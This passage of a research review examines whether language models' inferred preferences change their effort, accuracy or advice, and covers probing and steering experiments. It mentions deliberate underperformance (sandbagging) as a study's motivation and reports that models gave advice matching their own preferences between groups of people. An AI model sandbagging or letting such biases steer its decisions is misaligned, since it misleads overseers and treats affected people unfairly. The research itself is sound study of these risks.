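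Preferences had much less effect on performance. The models answered yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, a reading-comprehension test, after the prompt said that correct answers would help the user win money for a named entity. Accuracy rose with preference for the entity in two models (ρ = 0.55 and 0.64). It fell with preference in a third model, but the decline was significant on only one of the two sets of questions. The other two models showed no significant relationship.

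A correlation of 0.64 measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, not how much it rises. The model with that correlation scored 88.9% for the entities it liked least and 89.5% for those it liked most, a difference of about 64 answers out of 9,427. Even this small difference may not come from preference, because some entities' names could distract a model more than others.

Slama and colleagues found no significant effect on longer tasks, where the models used tools and worked in several steps. They used 53 tasks from GAIA, which tests research with tools, and 16 hacking challenges from Cybench, and named only each model's five most and five least preferred entities. With five runs per combination of task and entity, each group of five entities had 1,325 runs on GAIA and 400 on Cybench. If a model solves 80% of the tasks and the runs are independent, these samples give an 80%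 chance of detecting a gap of about four percentage points on GAIA and eight on Cybench. A gap as small as the one on BoolQ would almost certainly go undetected.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, motivated the study. Slama and colleagues make clear in the abstract, which the institute published in August 2026, that they did not measure it directly.

### Working for a preferred outcome

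Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences affect writing, where quality can vary more than on a yes-or-no question. They used seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted utilities to forced choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The outcomes were policies and numbers of lives saved, either of people of various religions and countries or of animals of various species. On average, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit.

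Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Each prompt had two versions, one with an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the 8,400 pairs of texts without seeing the promise.

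Just over half the pairs were ties. In the rest, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

The result would also be near 50% if the judges couldn't tell a good essay from a better one, or if the models wrote equally well whatever the prompt. To check for this, Zhou and Ackerman ran a second comparison in which both prompts promised money for a children's hospital, but one also asked for the greatest possible effort. The text written with that request won 76.8% of the time, and the advantage was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations.

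| Prompt whose win rate is shown | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Preferred outcome | Children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Request for maximum effort | No such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

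The effort control also helps set an upper limit on the effect of preference. The top of the interval for preferred outcomes is 3.6 points above an even split, while the effort request gained 26.8 points. If preferred outcomes improve the writing at all, the effect is probably less than a seventh of the effect of asking for effort.

The other comparisons rule out some further explanations. The models could have written better, because asking for effort produced better essays than the children's hospital prompt, while promising preferred outcomes did not. The promised outcome also had some influence, because harmful outcomes made the writing worse. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference.

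The win rate did not rise steadily with the gap in utility either, but it was highest, at 57.3%, in the tenth of pairs with the widest gap. If there were no effect, at least one of the ten groups would be that far from 50% only about 4% of the time, so the test is worth repeating with outcomes even further apart.

### What the null result rules out

The models' rankings depended heavily on the number saved. Within a single religion, species or country, utility rose almost perfectly with that number, and the highest-ranked religious outcomes saved 1,000 people while the lowest saved one. The models consistently chose to save more people but didn't write better when more lives were at stake, so the null result covers a very ordinary preference as well as the strange ones.

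Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices "should not be taken as evidence that those preferences have incentive value". This follows from their results, at least for the models and tasks they tested. Zhou and Ackerman also suggest that the method does not find desires like those of animals, and that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern, but these two conclusions need more support.

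A preference can guide choices without affecting effort. A translator who does her best for every client will translate equally well for a charity she loves and one she dislikes, but she may still donate only to the first. Training models to be helpful to all users could have the same effect. If a preference is a pattern in choices, the model can still have one despite the null result, which shows that the preference doesn't extend to the quality of its writing. The result is stronger evidence against the model having a desire, since we would normally expect a desire to affect effort as well as choices.

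A preference that doesn't affect effort can still do harm. The models that Slama and colleagues tested gave advice that matched their preferences without any incentive. If a model values people of one nationality above those of another, the risk is greatest in tasks where it must choose between them, such as allocating aid, and a test of essay quality would not detect that risk.

The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed. The effect of harmful outcomes is only partial evidence against this, because safety training could make a model react to a mention of weapons whether or not it believes the story. A stronger test would use a consequence that the model can observe, such as which task it gets next.

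*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) reports results that seem to point the other way. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. The ratings predicted which task a model would choose in a separate session, and they correlated at 0.33 to 0.41 with the quality of the work, as judged by a language model.

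But these correlations come from comparing different tasks, such as explaining code and counting to a billion. A model might rate a task highly because it is good at that kind of task, which would produce the correlation even if motivation had no effect on effort. When Nahum and colleagues kept the task the same and called it meaningless, quality fell, while promises and threats meant to motivate the models had mixed effects. In both studies, a discouraging message lowered quality more reliably than an attractive outcome raised it.

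Preferences inferred from choices do better at predicting more choices of a similar kind. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 descriptions of patients. The models estimated the probability of a disease and, separately, decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If a missed disease is R times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring is not an option, the model should diagnose when

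p > 1/(1 + R)

where p is its estimate of the probability. With R = 4, the threshold is 20%. A model that diagnoses at 25% but not at 15% is behaving as if R were somewhere between 3 and 5.7. Asking for the probability separates what the model believes from what it values, which a plain utility scale does not do.

Yamin and colleagues inferred relative costs that described the models' actions substantially better than the models' stated costs did. The models also had trouble adopting different costs supplied in the prompt.

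### Probes and steering

None of these experiments measures anything inside a model. A claim about internal principles, like the one Gu and colleagues based on KL divergence, requires evidence from the model's *activations*, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token.

A *probe* is a simple formula, often a classifier, that reads some quantity from the activations. To build one for preferences, a researcher records the activations x while the model reads about an option and finds the weights w and constant b that best predict the option's utility:

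predicted utility = w · x + b

The probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far the activations lie along it. The researcher then tests the probe on options not used to fit it.

*Steering* changes the activations while the model is running. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction v,

new activations = x + αv

and checks whether the model chooses differently. The number α sets the strength and sign of the push.

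If a direction predicts a model's choices, the information is present in the model, but the model may not use it to decide. If changing the direction changes the choices, the decision can depend on it. Suppose the railway's rule-follower is a program that stores the difference between the two totals of lost minutes in one memory cell and a copy in another, and reads only the original when it decides. A probe on the copy would predict every decision, but changing the copy would have no effect.

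Steering can also change choices for the wrong reason. Pushing the program towards the word "wait" would change its answers without affecting anything it computes about trains. Researchers should therefore swap the options and their labels, and compare the effect of steering with that of an equally large push in a random direction.

High probe accuracy also needs checking. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) first reported 84.5% accuracy for a linear probe that identified which of two replies a person had preferred, but the revised figure is about 61%.

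Kirin also points out that a linear probe can't show whether a model values each option separately or only compares them, because

w · (x_A − x_B) = w · x_A − w · x_B

A linear probe trained on differences between options in effect gives each option its own score, so its predictions can never form a cycle, even if the model's choices do. Finding a good linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a utility scale.

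### Directions that follow what a model prefers

The strongest evidence for a preference direction comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, by Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues. Their probes predicted the utilities of new tasks with a correlation of 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. The correlations were 0.83 and 0.87 for topics that were not in the probes' training data.

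A probe could predict a model's preferences by recognising a task's subject rather than how much the model favours it. To check this, the researchers trained a similar probe on a separate model that only encodes text, and it predicted less well. They then told Gemma to play an evil character. Gemma's probe had scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones, but now scored them 1.15 points above. The text-encoding probe still scored harmless tasks higher. This suggests that Gemma's probe at least partly tracked the evaluation that went with the role.

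In Gemma, the researchers also pushed one task along this direction and the other task the opposite way. The probability of choosing a task rose from about 1% at the strongest negative push to 99% at the strongest positive one, while pushing along a random direction had no effect. The same method did not produce this swing in Qwen, even though Qwen's probe was more accurate. They also found that the direction they used is one of several independent directions that predict preferences.

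The direction may represent something broader than preference, perhaps closer to approval or agreement. It also separated true statements from false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a single axis in several models that represents both what is good and what is true. Pushing a model along that axis made it write a rationale for the resulting judgment, even when this made it less accurate.

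In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and used the stories to find a direction in the model's activations for each emotion. They then asked the model to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and gave each activity an Elo rating based on the choices. The activation of the "blissful" direction correlated with the ratings at 0.71, and that of "hostile" at −0.74. These correlations are strong given that the researchers found the directions without using any choices. With 64 activities, the best of 171 unrelated directions would typically reach a correlation of less than 0.4.

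Adding "blissful" to the words that described an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons against equals would win 77% of them after the first change and 15% after the second. But these additions may have changed how the model understood the activity. If "format data into tables" came to read like a description of something delightful, the model might choose it more often without any change in its preferences.

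*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that directions derived from behavioural measures, such as certainty equivalents, steered models better than directions derived from contrasting texts. This held for risky choices, judgements of risk and writing about risky events. An effect across all three is better evidence of a general attitude to risk than an effect on gambles alone.

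Researchers also use "value" to mean predicted success. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small set of neurons that encode the expected reward from a model's current state. This prediction is closer to a belief than a preference, since a model could predict that it will do well at a task it would rather avoid.

### A smaller sum soon or a larger one later

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, searched for the parts of a model that decide between earlier and later rewards. Their main subject was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model that answers without writing out its reasoning first. They describe a temporal preference by a weight λ that depends on the delay t, so that a reward r has the value

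V = λ(t) × r

Suppose λ is 0.9 at six months and 0.15 at ten years. Then $20,000 in six months is worth $18,000, and $100,000 in ten years is worth $15,000, so the agent takes the earlier sum. If the later sum is $300,000 instead, it is worth $45,000 and the agent waits.

The researchers combined probes with two other methods to find where the model makes this choice. *Attribution* uses gradients to estimate how strongly each component affects the answer. *Activation patching* tests cause and effect directly by replacing a component's activations with those from a different prompt and recording how the answer changes. All the methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, about half the network. Within that range, the attention part of layer 24 stood out in every method except probing.

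A probe distinguished short-term from long-term orientation best at layer 26, with 99.2% accuracy, but steering there had only a weak effect. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. The strongest usable steering, at layer 22, multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, which would raise a 50% chance to 77%. Slightly stronger steering made the model's writing worse. One possible reason steering was weak at layer 26 is that the model has mostly settled its answer by then, so the probe reads a result that is no longer easy to change. The researchers call their evidence on steering "suggestive".

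They also tested whether probes in this region could detect something unrelated to time. A probe for the reliability of a chain of reasoning reached about 95% accuracy from layer 19 to layer 31, so high accuracy there does not show that the region specialises in temporal preference.

In a separate test of behaviour, the researchers gave 960 prompts to each of 30 models. Every prompt offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. They varied the deadline, the size of the later sum, the order of the options, their labels (a and b, or x and y) and the framing of the decision.

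If the deadline is one, two or five years away, only the earlier sum arrives in time, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 still chose the later one 47% to 53% of the time. When the options swapped places, it chose the same sum again in at most 6% of cases, so it behaved as if it were picking whichever option came first rather than as if it were indifferent between the sums. Neither the labels nor the size of the reward made much difference at these deadlines, though labels mattered more for some other models.

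When the prompt gave no deadline, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was much steadier. The table shows how often five of the models chose the later sum in that case.

| Model | Earlier sum listed first | Later sum listed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | 62% |
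| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | 55% |

Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 mostly picked whichever option was listed second, although their averages suggest a mild preference for waiting. With a deadline of one to five years, however, Sonnet 4.6 always chose the sum that would arrive in time. A model can therefore follow a clear rule when the facts settle the question and otherwise choose by position.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models passed the deadline test with a simple cutoff, choosing the earlier sum for any deadline under ten years, rather than by reasoning about which sum would arrive in time. Their data can't show this for Opus 4.7, because the later sum always arrived after exactly ten years and a model that reasoned perfectly would switch at the same point. Moving the later payment to year eight and setting a deadline of nine years would distinguish the two explanations.

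The small Qwen model's activations contained much more detail about time horizons than its choices did. Prompts with different time horizons formed ordered groups, from seconds to centuries. These groups merged into two, one for each answer, at the point where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The model represented the time horizon but often failed to use it. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) describes a similar gap in agents that move around a grid or choose products to click on. It reads the value of each possible action from the agent's activations, ranks the actions by value, and compares that ranking with what the agent does.

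The results also depended on how patience was measured. On a standard questionnaire about choosing between money now and money later, the Qwen models seemed three to eight times as patient as people. When the researchers searched for the exact sum at which a model would switch between the two, they found extreme and inconsistent impatience. A direction fitted to one of these measures might not predict results on the other.

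### From a direction to a preference

A direction may have little effect on how a model normally chooses, even if steering along it changes the model's choices. Suppose a push of 10 units along a direction raises the probability of a choice from 50% to 99%, an increase of 4.6 in log-odds. If the effect is proportional, one unit adds 0.46. Suppose also that two ordinary tasks differ by one unit along this direction, and the model chooses one of them 95% of the time, a log-odds of 2.94. The direction then accounts for only about 16% of that preference. Researchers who report steering results should also report how much the options differ along the direction without steering.

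Another useful test is to set both options to the same value along the direction. If the model still chooses as before, it must be able to make the choice without a difference along that direction. This could well happen in Gemma, where several independent directions carry the same information.

Steering could also help explain why preferences predicted advice but not the quality of writing. Slama and colleagues suggest using it to test for a causal link between preferences and behaviour. A researcher could use forced choices to find a preference direction in an open-weight model, then strengthen or weaken it where a charity's name appears. The model would then advise a donor in one session and write an essay for that charity's benefit in another. If only the advice changed, the preference would affect the model's choices but not its effort. If neither changed, the direction would probably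 be specific to the forced-choice format. If the essay also improved, the preference could act as an incentive, and the outcomes promised in Zhou and Ackerman's prompts may have been too weak to trigger it.
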